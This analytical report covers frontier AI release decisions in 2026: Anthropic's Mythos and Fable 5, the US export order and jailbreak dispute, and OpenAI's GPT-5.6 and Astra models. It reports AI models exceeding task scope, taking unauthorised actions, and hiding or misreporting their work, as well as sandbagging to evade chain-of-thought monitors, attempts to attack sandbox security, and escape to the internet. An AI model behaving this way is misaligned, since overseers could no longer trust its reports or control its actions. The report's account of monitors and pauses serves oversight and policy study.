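Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* makes the commercial case for limited release in more detail. A chip that runs Mythos for one customer cannot serve another at the same time, so the main cost of selling it widely would be the other business Anthropic gave up. Subscribers who pay a flat fee would make the shortage worse, since their heavy use would bring in no extra money. Limited release also makes the model harder to copy through distillation, in which a rival trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic had accused three Chinese developers of doing this to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, it gave Fable 5 classifiers that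 flag distillation attempts, as *Behold Mythos!* describes.

US officials also worried about computing capacity. At the end of April, the White House objected to Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access, which would have brought the total to about 120. The Next Web reports that officials feared misuse and worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many organisations without slowing the model down for government users, which included the National Security Agency. According to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, officials including David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, believed that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. OpenAI made much the same claim in a note to investors, though it had an obvious interest in doing so.

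An Anthropic spokesperson denied this in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), saying "Compute is not a constraint." The denial gained some support on 2 June, when Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company was adding about 150 organisations, more than twice as many as the White House had objected to five weeks earlier. But the spokesperson was answering a question about adding organisations to the programme. Anthropic could have had enough compute for 200 selected organisations but far too little to offer the model to everyone who pays for Claude.

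The way Anthropic restricted the model is better evidence against the commercial explanation. A company that is only short of chips can raise the price, limit each customer's use or start a waiting list. It doesn't need to forbid every use except cybersecurity, or give away up to $100 million worth of scarce computing capacity. Stratechery replies that the chosen partners included companies able and willing to pay high prices. That is true of Apple or JPMorganChase, but hardly of volunteers who maintain free software.

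The June release of Fable 5 does not settle the question. Fable 5 came with the kind of safeguards Anthropic had said it needed, which fits the safety explanation. But it was also a new model that may have been cheaper to run, and Anthropic had been making deals for more computing capacity.

Cost would probably have delayed a general release even if the model had been harmless, since Anthropic's draft made efficiency a condition. The security risk better explains who got access in the meantime and how they could use it. In its April announcement, Anthropic said it needed better safeguards before offering such models widely, but did not repeat the efficiency condition, which outsiders know about only because of the leak.

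A developer with an AGI-level system could likewise truthfully cite safety as a reason for delaying release without mentioning a shortage of chips. Ending the delay would require both new safeguards and new data centres, so outsiders who knew only the stated reason would have little basis for predicting when it would end.

### What the system card revealed and left out

Anthropic had never before published a system card for a model it was not selling to the general public. Without the card, outsiders would not have known when internal use began or that a review had come first. Anthropic also says in the card, in a passage quoted in the online post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, that it had come to use the model "quite broadly", often with wider permissions and less frequent human involvement than earlier models had. The model was usually reliable, but on rare occasions it took reckless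 measures to finish a difficult task, and earlier versions sometimes seemed to hide that they had done so.

Anthropic also acknowledged limits in its testing. Late in the process, it found mistakes that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities and to trust its monitoring of the model's written reasoning too much. Mythos Preview had also reached the top of the scale on many of the company's objective tests, so Anthropic relied more on noisy trends and staff impressions.

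This uncertainty affected the question most relevant to AGI, which is whether the model was greatly speeding up AI research. Anthropic's threshold is the point at which AI compresses two years of progress into one. The model had improved faster than the previous trend, but Anthropic attributed this to other causes and concluded, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that the model had not crossed the threshold. Outsiders could read the reasoning but could not independently measure how much work the model was doing inside the company.

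The card's section on training is much less informative. It describes the data as a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, other datasets and text written by other models. It gives neither the model's size nor the date training ended, so nobody outside Anthropic can work out how long the model existed before 24 February.

The card also came out six weeks after Anthropic began using the model internally. Anthropic publishes separate Risk Reports about its models, but the latest one before the card covered no model more capable than Opus 4.6. The public therefore had no assessment of the more powerful model that staff were using on the company's own systems during those six weeks.

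Most readers could not check the results. AISI and METR could run tests because Anthropic had given them the model, and curl's maintainer could disagree with Anthropic because he had seen what the model found in his own code. Researchers without access could look for inconsistencies in the 244-page document, but they could not repeat the experiments.

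## Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6: two interventions by the US government

In June 2026 the US government intervened in the release of two frontier models. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5, which had become generally available three days earlier. All customers lost access to the model until 1 July. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. It made the model generally available on 9 July. Anthropic had to obey the order, but OpenAI could have refused the request, at least in principle.

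### The order and what prompted it

The order covered both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version of the same model with fewer safeguards, which Anthropic had given to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday. The order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing the models, including those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic's other models remained available.

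The trigger was a report from Amazon, a Glasswing partner. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to word requests that got around the model's safeguards, and used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The law firm Steptoe cites Axios reporting that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the concern to senior officials.

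Officials may have made a request before issuing the order. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that the administration asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, resisted. If the request came before the order, as seems likely, OpenAI had a recent example of what could happen to a company that refused.

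### How using a model can count as an export

The Commerce Department can require a US company to get a licence before it sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. It usually does this by publishing a list of controlled items that every exporter must follow, but it can also write privately to a single company to say that a particular kind of export now needs a licence. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic one of these private letters, known as an "is informed" letter.

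The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

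Those provisions could justify a ban on sending the model to China, but the department needed the "deemed export" rule to restrict access by a foreigner in California. Under this rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an American chip company shows controlled designs to a French engineer in Texas, the law treats that as an export to France. US citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign persons, but an Anthropic researcher on a temporary work visa does.

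The last step, treating access to a model over the internet as a release of the model itself, was new. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this "a considerable stretch", because a customer types a prompt, gets an answer, and never sees the weights, the design or the source code. The Commerce Department had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of programs in the cloud is not an export, and Mayer Brown notes that all three were still on the department's website. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. This suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power.

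The department's best argument concerns distillation. If a foreign laboratory can copy a model's abilities by asking it enough questions, access does give away some of the technology. The Harvard essay responds that engineers can sometimes reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the deemed-export rule covers only the source code. Access has therefore not counted as a release before just because someone could extract the technology with enough work.

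Three days after the order, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the legal authority was plausible but the facts were unclear. He has also suggested that a single answer from a model might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. That would avoid the dispute over what counts as a release, since the customer clearly receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter named the two models and did not mention any particular kind of answer.

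The order's worldwide reach is harder to defend. The military-intelligence regulation concerns a limited set of countries, but the order applied to Canadians and Britons as well as Russians. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for using this regulation to require a licence for every foreigner.

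Most of this uncertainty is about customers. The Harvard essay accepts that giving staff direct access to the weights probably is a release of technology, because the weights and the design together make up the working model. Export law may therefore give the government a firmer legal basis for restricting foreign researchers inside a developer than for restricting the public. If a company built an AGI-level system and never sold it, an order like this one could still bar some of its researchers from using it, while colleagues who were citizens or permanent residents kept their access.

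Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. It argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The controls ended a week later, which left the court little time to decide whether they were lawful.

### Why a rule about nationality closed the model to everyone

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality while people were using the model. According to R Street Institute, a think tank, cloud services typically have only a customer's email address, internet address and answers to a registration form, which doesn't ask about nationality. Anyone can disguise their location with a virtual private network, and even perfect location data would not have shown that a user living in Texas was a foreign national.

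Business customers made compliance harder. When a company builds a model into its sales software or programming tools, requests from many employees can reach Anthropic through one account. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that the rule could also cover this indirect use. Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of its customers' employees to comply while keeping the models on sale.

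Anthropic could have applied for licences, but these would have had to cover every foreign national with access to Fable 5, which the company said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic instead shut off both models for all users.

A nationality rule is much easier to satisfy under limited release than under general availability. A developer can check the nationality of staff at a hundred selected organisations, or get the government to exempt those organisations by name. It cannot check the general public at short notice, so it has to cut off Americans along with everyone else. Developers could prepare for another order by collecting proof of nationality when people sign up. Many customers would object, though, and an American could still pass the model's answers to a foreigner.

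### Whether the order was justified

Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific reasons and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, but its main objection was that the jailbreak was minor.

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past them should still reach only harmless material. It calls this a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic judged that Amazon's technique reached only material within this margin. The worst kind of jailbreak is a universal one, which unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour. Anthropic said nobody had found one for Fable 5 by 30 June.

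Anthropic also tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit the one flaw. These results are fairly strong evidence that Amazon's examples were harmless, even though they come from Anthropic, which had the most to lose. They are weaker evidence that the technique was harmless, since somebody might have extended it to flaws that only Fable 5 could find.

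The government's own assessment is harder to judge. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, denied that the order had been based on a phone call from Amazon (S&P Global, 2026). He said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", and that such assessments are made at CAISI, the department's testing centre. But Anthropic reported on 30 June that CAISI's researchers had tested both the safeguards Fable 5 launched with and the improved ones, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, it is hard to see how CAISI's findings alone could have justified withdrawing the model.

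Outside opinion did not split strictly along party lines. Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator, said he agreed with the administration and called the models' reach into federal and financial systems "very concerning". Security specialists led by Alex Stamos urged the government in an open letter to lift the controls, arguing that the restrictions had taken the best models away from defenders. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the use of the deemed-export rule "just absurd".

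Anthropic's most important argument was that removing a model from sale over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied the same standard to everyone. That seems right if officials applied it consistently, because no developer can yet make a model that resists every such jailbreak. Only limited release would then be possible. The standard would be even harder to meet for a system with AGI-level ability, because a jailbreak could unlock a greater number of dangerous abilities.

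The company did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It wanted Congress to create a process by statute, with clear rules and a technical basis.

Legislators had similar complaints. The technology site Tech Jack Solutions reports that members of both parties wrote to Lutnick on 18 June asking him to explain the order's legal and technical basis. Bloomberg had published Lutnick's own letter two days earlier. Until then, outsiders such as the legal site Just Security had to infer from press reports which law he had used. His letter cited the provisions but did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

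At the July hearing, Kessler confirmed that the order had not gone through an interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally help review export licence applications, but he said an "is informed" letter does not need their formal approval. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should look harder at the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

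### How access came back

Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, two weeks after the first. It exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. According to Bove, more than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access to the model. The letter did not exempt anyone from the requirement for Fable 5.

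Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, therefore returned before Fable 5, the version that Anthropic had built for the public. The government knew which organisations would have Mythos 5 and could expect them to use it for defence, while anyone might use Fable 5. This sequence suggests that officials put more weight on knowing who had access than on the safeguards inside the model.

To get Fable 5 back on sale, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Fable 5 was already a restricted version of Anthropic's best model, and the new classifier made it slightly worse for other users by blocking harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

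The company also promised to give government officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It would also tell them about significant jailbreaks, supply computing power for government research, and help write a voluntary industry standard. It began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft rates a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work the attacker still has to do, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would have scored very low on the first criterion.

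Anthropic also had reasons other than safety to settle. Bove notes that it had filed to go public, and that investors would worry about the government's ability to switch off its products. The Defense Department had also labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Nobody has shown that this dispute influenced the June order, but it is hard to rule out because the government issued the order in a private letter and published no criteria.

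The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after being unavailable to customers for 19 days. At 15 points a year on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, the frontier advances by less than one point in 19 days, so the delay itself did little to widen the gap between what the public could use and what the developers could use.

Testing before release may not prevent another such order. In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic had worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, who spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. The US government still issued its order three days after release, in response to another company's finding. General availability gives far more people a chance to find a problem, so a developer that wants to avoid a sudden withdrawal may keep a model in limited release for longer.

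### GPT-5.6: a delay by agreement

On the day Anthropic regained part of its access, OpenAI announced three models in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026): Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI had shown officials its plans and the models' abilities in advance. At the officials' request, it began the release with a "small group of trusted partners", and it told the government who was taking part.

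OpenAI said in the announcement that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, but not how many partners there were or whether officials had approved them. OpenAI may have drawn up the list alone, or officials may have had an effective veto. The government's role was clearer in the arrangement for Mythos 5, because the government itself had exempted the partners from a licence requirement.

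Executive Order 14409 had directed agencies to set up the voluntary framework for up to 30 days of government testing. According to S&P Global's summary, developers could also work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access. The request to OpenAI resembled this procedure but came before the framework existed. OpenAI described the preview as a short-term step while it worked with the administration to develop the framework and "a repeatable process for future model releases".

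OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, developers, businesses, defenders and partners in other countries. It still complied with the request because it considered this the best route to a broad release within weeks.

The government's request was probably not the only reason for the 13 days. OpenAI also wanted to test whether its new safeguards would interfere with legitimate work, and it cited uncertainty about Sol's abilities as a reason for a phased release. Sol matched Claude Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, while producing about a third as much text. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that the model was below the highest cyber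 threshold in its safety policy. OpenAI might have chosen a short preview without the government's request, but it said nothing to suggest that it would have limited the preview to partners known to the government.

The delay applied to the whole family of models, including Terra, which OpenAI described as about as capable as GPT-5.5 at half the price. GPT-5.5 was already on sale, so Terra seemed to offer customers mainly a lower price. But it may have been better at hacking than its general ability would suggest, since OpenAI reported strong cyber results for all three models.

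### An order compared with a request

| | Order to Anthropic | Request to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding; foreign nationals' access required a licence | None |
| Published criteria | None | None |
| Ways to contest it | Licence application, lawsuit, negotiation | Refusal, with an order as a possible response |
| Length | Controls for 18 days; no Fable 5 for 19 | 13 days |
| Use by the developer's own staff | Foreign nationals barred from Mythos 5 until 26 June and from Fable 5 until 30 June | No limit announced |

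The two interventions differed less in practice than in legal force. At the July hearing, Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to cooperate if it did not volunteer. Kessler answered that any company tempted to ignore the executive order's procedure now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict its models. OpenAI had complied by then, and there is no public evidence that anyone threatened it, but it made its decision while Anthropic's public model was still offline.

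A request can also be harder to challenge than an order. Legion LegalTech could bring its case because there was an order for a court to overturn. When a developer agrees to a delay, its customers have no such order to challenge. A developer that wants to keep good relations with its regulator may also not complain much, so OpenAI's public statement that it disliked the process was unusually useful to outsiders.

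Neither company could have looked up in advance which abilities would lead the government to act. Mayer Brown describes one fix, in which Commerce could identify the technical properties that concern it and then add models with those properties to a temporary category in its public list of controlled items. Developers would then have a common threshold to plan around. That threshold could also lead to longer delays, since it would apply automatically to every model above it, including ones officials would otherwise have ignored.

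The effect on internal use matters most for a system of AGI-level ability. OpenAI announced no limit on its staff, and the order to Anthropic affected only foreign nationals, so its American researchers could lawfully use Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to build the next model while the order was in force. A government that blocks only outside access therefore leaves the developer free to move further ahead of the public, and the gap grows the longer the block lasts.

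June's delays were short partly because the problems could be fixed quickly. Anthropic could train a classifier against one specific technique in about two weeks. If officials were worried about a system's general ability to do research or plan an attack, there would be no comparable fix, and the arrangement of 26 June could continue indefinitely, with only the developer's staff and about 100 approved organisations able to use the system. The voluntary route has a clearer limit. A full 30 days of government testing followed by a preview as long as GPT-5.6's would take 43 days, or less if the testing overlapped with the developer's own.

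### Federal review by December 2026

The administration finished its voluntary testing framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released it. Developers may have known by then what the government expected of them, but their customers and most researchers did not. Outsiders could not tell whether a delayed model was in routine review or had run into problems.

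On 29 September President Trump signed an executive order promoting "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI, and announced an agreement with technology companies, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Leaders from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed the accord, and reports differ on whether Amazon and Microsoft did too. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them.

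RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), an approving article on a conservative site, quotes the accord's four commitments. Each company commits to monitoring its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats and to models that break into other systems. An internal team will check that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess them. An independent board committee will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

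The accord covers training, so it applies to models the public has never seen, which is an improvement on tests scheduled just before release. But the auditors report to the company's own board, and none of the four commitments gives the government or the public a right to see the results or requires a company to delay a release. Even RedState's writer, who had spent 30 years in regulated industries such as medical devices, said he could not see what standards the auditors would apply. The accord is also voluntary, so a company could ignore it without breaking the law.

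CAISI remained the government's main tester under a new name, CAISSI. NIST, its parent institute, describes it on its official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, as industry's primary contact in the government for testing and joint research on commercial systems. Companies choose whether to cooperate, and CAISSI does not license models or approve their release.

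The centre was also poorly equipped for a larger job. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story from 8 November, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been filling in since. The centre had stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems, and in August Congress began asking why.

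Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that political appointees would alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money and influence. Both could happen, but the centre has already stopped publishing its findings. Either way, that is a serious loss for people trying to learn about unreleased models, because government testers may see a model before anyone else outside the company.

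Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding. A House committee advanced the bill on 25 June, during the Fable 5 shutdown. A permanent centre would be harder for a president to abolish or neglect, but giving it the power to stop releases would be a separate and much larger step.

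*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Leadership Now Project, an association of business leaders, called for the government to have the authority to halt the deployment of AI models that pose catastrophic risks. Anthropic has proposed also letting the government block training. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative, was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill she had drafted with Obernolte. Her new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help to build their successors with little human involvement. Some state AI laws already require disclosures about unreleased models, and the bill would override state AI laws only where they are less strict.

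Any body given the power to halt releases will need enough staff to use it well. Testing a system of AGI-level ability within 30 days would be a big task for a centre with $10 million a year and no permanent director. If the centre could not finish in time, it would have to let the model be released without a proper assessment or ask for an extension. The developer could refuse an extension under the voluntary framework. If the government had a legal power to block the release, it could insist on one, and a shortage of testers would then become another reason for a finished system to remain unreleased.

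## GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra: a developer applies its own safety rules

Under its own safety rules, OpenAI released one frontier model in September 2026 and withheld the next. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, after pausing parts of its development, but kept the model's strongest hacking abilities from ordinary customers. On 28 September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within the limits of its tasks or report accurately what it had done. US officials had ordered the restrictions on Fable 5 and requested the delay of GPT-5.6, but OpenAI wrote the rules for the Astra models, judged the test results and made the decisions itself.

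### How a test result becomes a release decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with AI abilities that could lead to severe harm, which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets two capability thresholds in each area. A model at the High level makes an existing danger significantly worse, while one at the Critical level creates an unprecedented kind of danger.

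| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | Secure the model; add safeguards against misuse before release, and against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or invent and carry out new attacks on such targets when given only a general goal | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls for this level |

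The process starts with automated tests. Staff run them on a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its strongest settings, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI decides in advance which scores suggest that a model has reached a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper study, such as having human experts try to misuse the model. If the model has crossed the threshold, the panel reads a second report, which covers the safeguards. It can then recommend releasing the model, releasing it under different conditions or strengthening the safeguards.

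The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision. The same person appoints the panel's members, can decide without them, and may accept whatever risk remains. A committee of the board can review decisions and demand reports, and the full board can reverse them. A high score therefore leads the people who run the company to discuss and judge whether the safeguards are good enough, but it does not automatically block a release.

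The rules also apply before release. OpenAI must secure a model rated High during development, and the rules for Critical models apply even if the company never plans to sell them. This partly answers METR's complaint in early 2025 that tests just before release come too late to deal with the dangers of internal use.

### How GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, which was still in development. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had reached this conclusion only the night before, based on expert opinion and test results from the previous few days. It paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. The public therefore learned of a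 possible danger in an unreleased model within a day of OpenAI's conclusion, whereas OpenAI had disclosed its safety findings on GPT-4 only at release.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, contains the deciding evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test on which GPT-5.6 Sol had matched Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a newer version of the test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra took control of the program far more often than Sol while writing much less text. During the test, it also found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack.

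Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built a complete attack on the browser, so that opening a single web file let the attacker run commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. In June, Sol had found only the building blocks of such attacks.

Whether this meets the definition of Critical is still a matter of judgement. The definition requires exploits of all severity levels in "many" well-defended systems, but the expert tests OpenAI described involved one browser and one operating system. OpenAI chose the more cautious label, even though it brought stricter duties.

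In the same announcement, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. It declined to give a specific date, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), but the rollout began two days later. Outsiders had known for almost four weeks that the model might be Critical, but they had only two days to examine OpenAI's reasons for the formal decision before the release.

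OpenAI had to guard against two dangers. The first was that people would use Astra to attack others. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol, and OpenAI uses separate classifiers to catch some of the rest. The second was that Astra would do something harmful that nobody had asked for. To test for this, OpenAI gave the models the hardest tasks from the evaluation during which its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, along with an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

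These results are encouraging, but Astra was also harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the written reasoning they produce while working. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra had more control over this text than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught.

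That is a problem for any rule that depends on test scores, because a model that hides its ability could score below a threshold that its real ability exceeds. OpenAI found this behaviour mainly when it told the model to evade monitoring, and in its other tests Astra broke restrictions less often than Sol. Hidden ability would not change Astra's cyber rating, which was already the highest, but the possibility of it would make a low score from a later model less reassuring.

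### Whether OpenAI halted development

The framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. The company instead made a series of partial pauses, some of which had other causes.

| What OpenAI stopped | When (2026) | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, after the July break-in | The break-in at Hugging Face |
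| Work with Astra that fell short of the new security requirements | From 7 August, with much of it still paused on 18 August | Possible Critical cyber ability |
| Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | Unfinished safety and security requirements |
| Training and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A model in training had reached the internet |

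Some training and evaluation of Astra continued in August. OpenAI can defend this under its own rules. On 7 August it had only failed to rule out the Critical level, and the instruction to halt applies only until the company has specified safeguards, which it was then doing. But the framework also requires extra safeguards for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, and the company was still deciding on those while smaller training runs went ahead.

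OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. It seems not to have done so. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, still describes the update as a plan, and two weeks later the company judged Astra against the existing thresholds. It described many of the new safeguards in detail, but does not appear to have published a Critical standard that outsiders could compare them with.

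The new safeguards were still substantial. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff should stop the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

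The company said the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) put the computing cost of investigating the Hugging Face break-in at $4 million to $15 million. That is small for a company raising money at a valuation of more than a trillion dollars, so the lost research time probably mattered more.

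OpenAI stopped training again on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its services. Some of these let the agents reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the problems it found and resumed training on 1 October.

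OpenAI's most capable models now train without live internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes an "offline world" of stored web pages that models can browse instead. OpenAI plans to keep this restriction until its safeguards are good enough to allow wider access, but has not said what would qualify. It announced in late October that it had resumed training about three weeks earlier, as Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports. The day before that announcement, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

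An outsider following the news could therefore know that OpenAI had stopped training but not that it had started again. A pause in training is harder to check than a delayed release, because customers can see whether a product is on sale.

### What customers got on release day

OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its programme for trusted users. Paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to get it over the following days. OpenAI opened advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to add more defenders later through a tier called Daybreak Blue. The public version could help with defensive tasks such as checking code for security problems but blocked requests to create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

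The release was therefore limited in function as well as staggered over time. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertises the perfect score on ExploitBench. But the company had noted two days earlier that its cyber results reflected Daybreak Blue access, not the default version. A customer who subscribed after reading the launch page would not get the abilities behind that score.

Some of the restrictions also affect people who are not trying to hack anything. OpenAI warned that its monitor might flag legitimate work as unauthorised, especially when the model works by itself for a long time. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but when a company has built Astra into its own software, the task stops. Accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk also get a model that refuses a broader range of requests, so two people who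 pay the same price can have models with different practical abilities.

This makes it hard to give the model a single release lag. OpenAI was already training Astra when it paused some of that work after the July break-in, so some version existed more than a month before the public release. Customers could use the model for spreadsheets and ordinary programming from September, but not all of them could use it to write exploits, and OpenAI gave no date for when they would.

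OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", as reported in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The slogan does not establish that Astra meets any particular definition of AGI, but it suggests how a company might release a system that does. The company could truthfully announce that AGI was available to everyone while keeping its most powerful uses for approved organisations.

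### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and Codex as soon as October. The Wall Street Journal first reported on 28 September that the company had dropped the plan, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have announced the decision if the newspaper had not reported it.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". It also fell short in how it told users about its work. TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, which relays the Journal's account, reports that the model sometimes went beyond what the user had asked for and took actions without permission. It also obscured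 what it had done, and could imply that it had finished a task when it had not.

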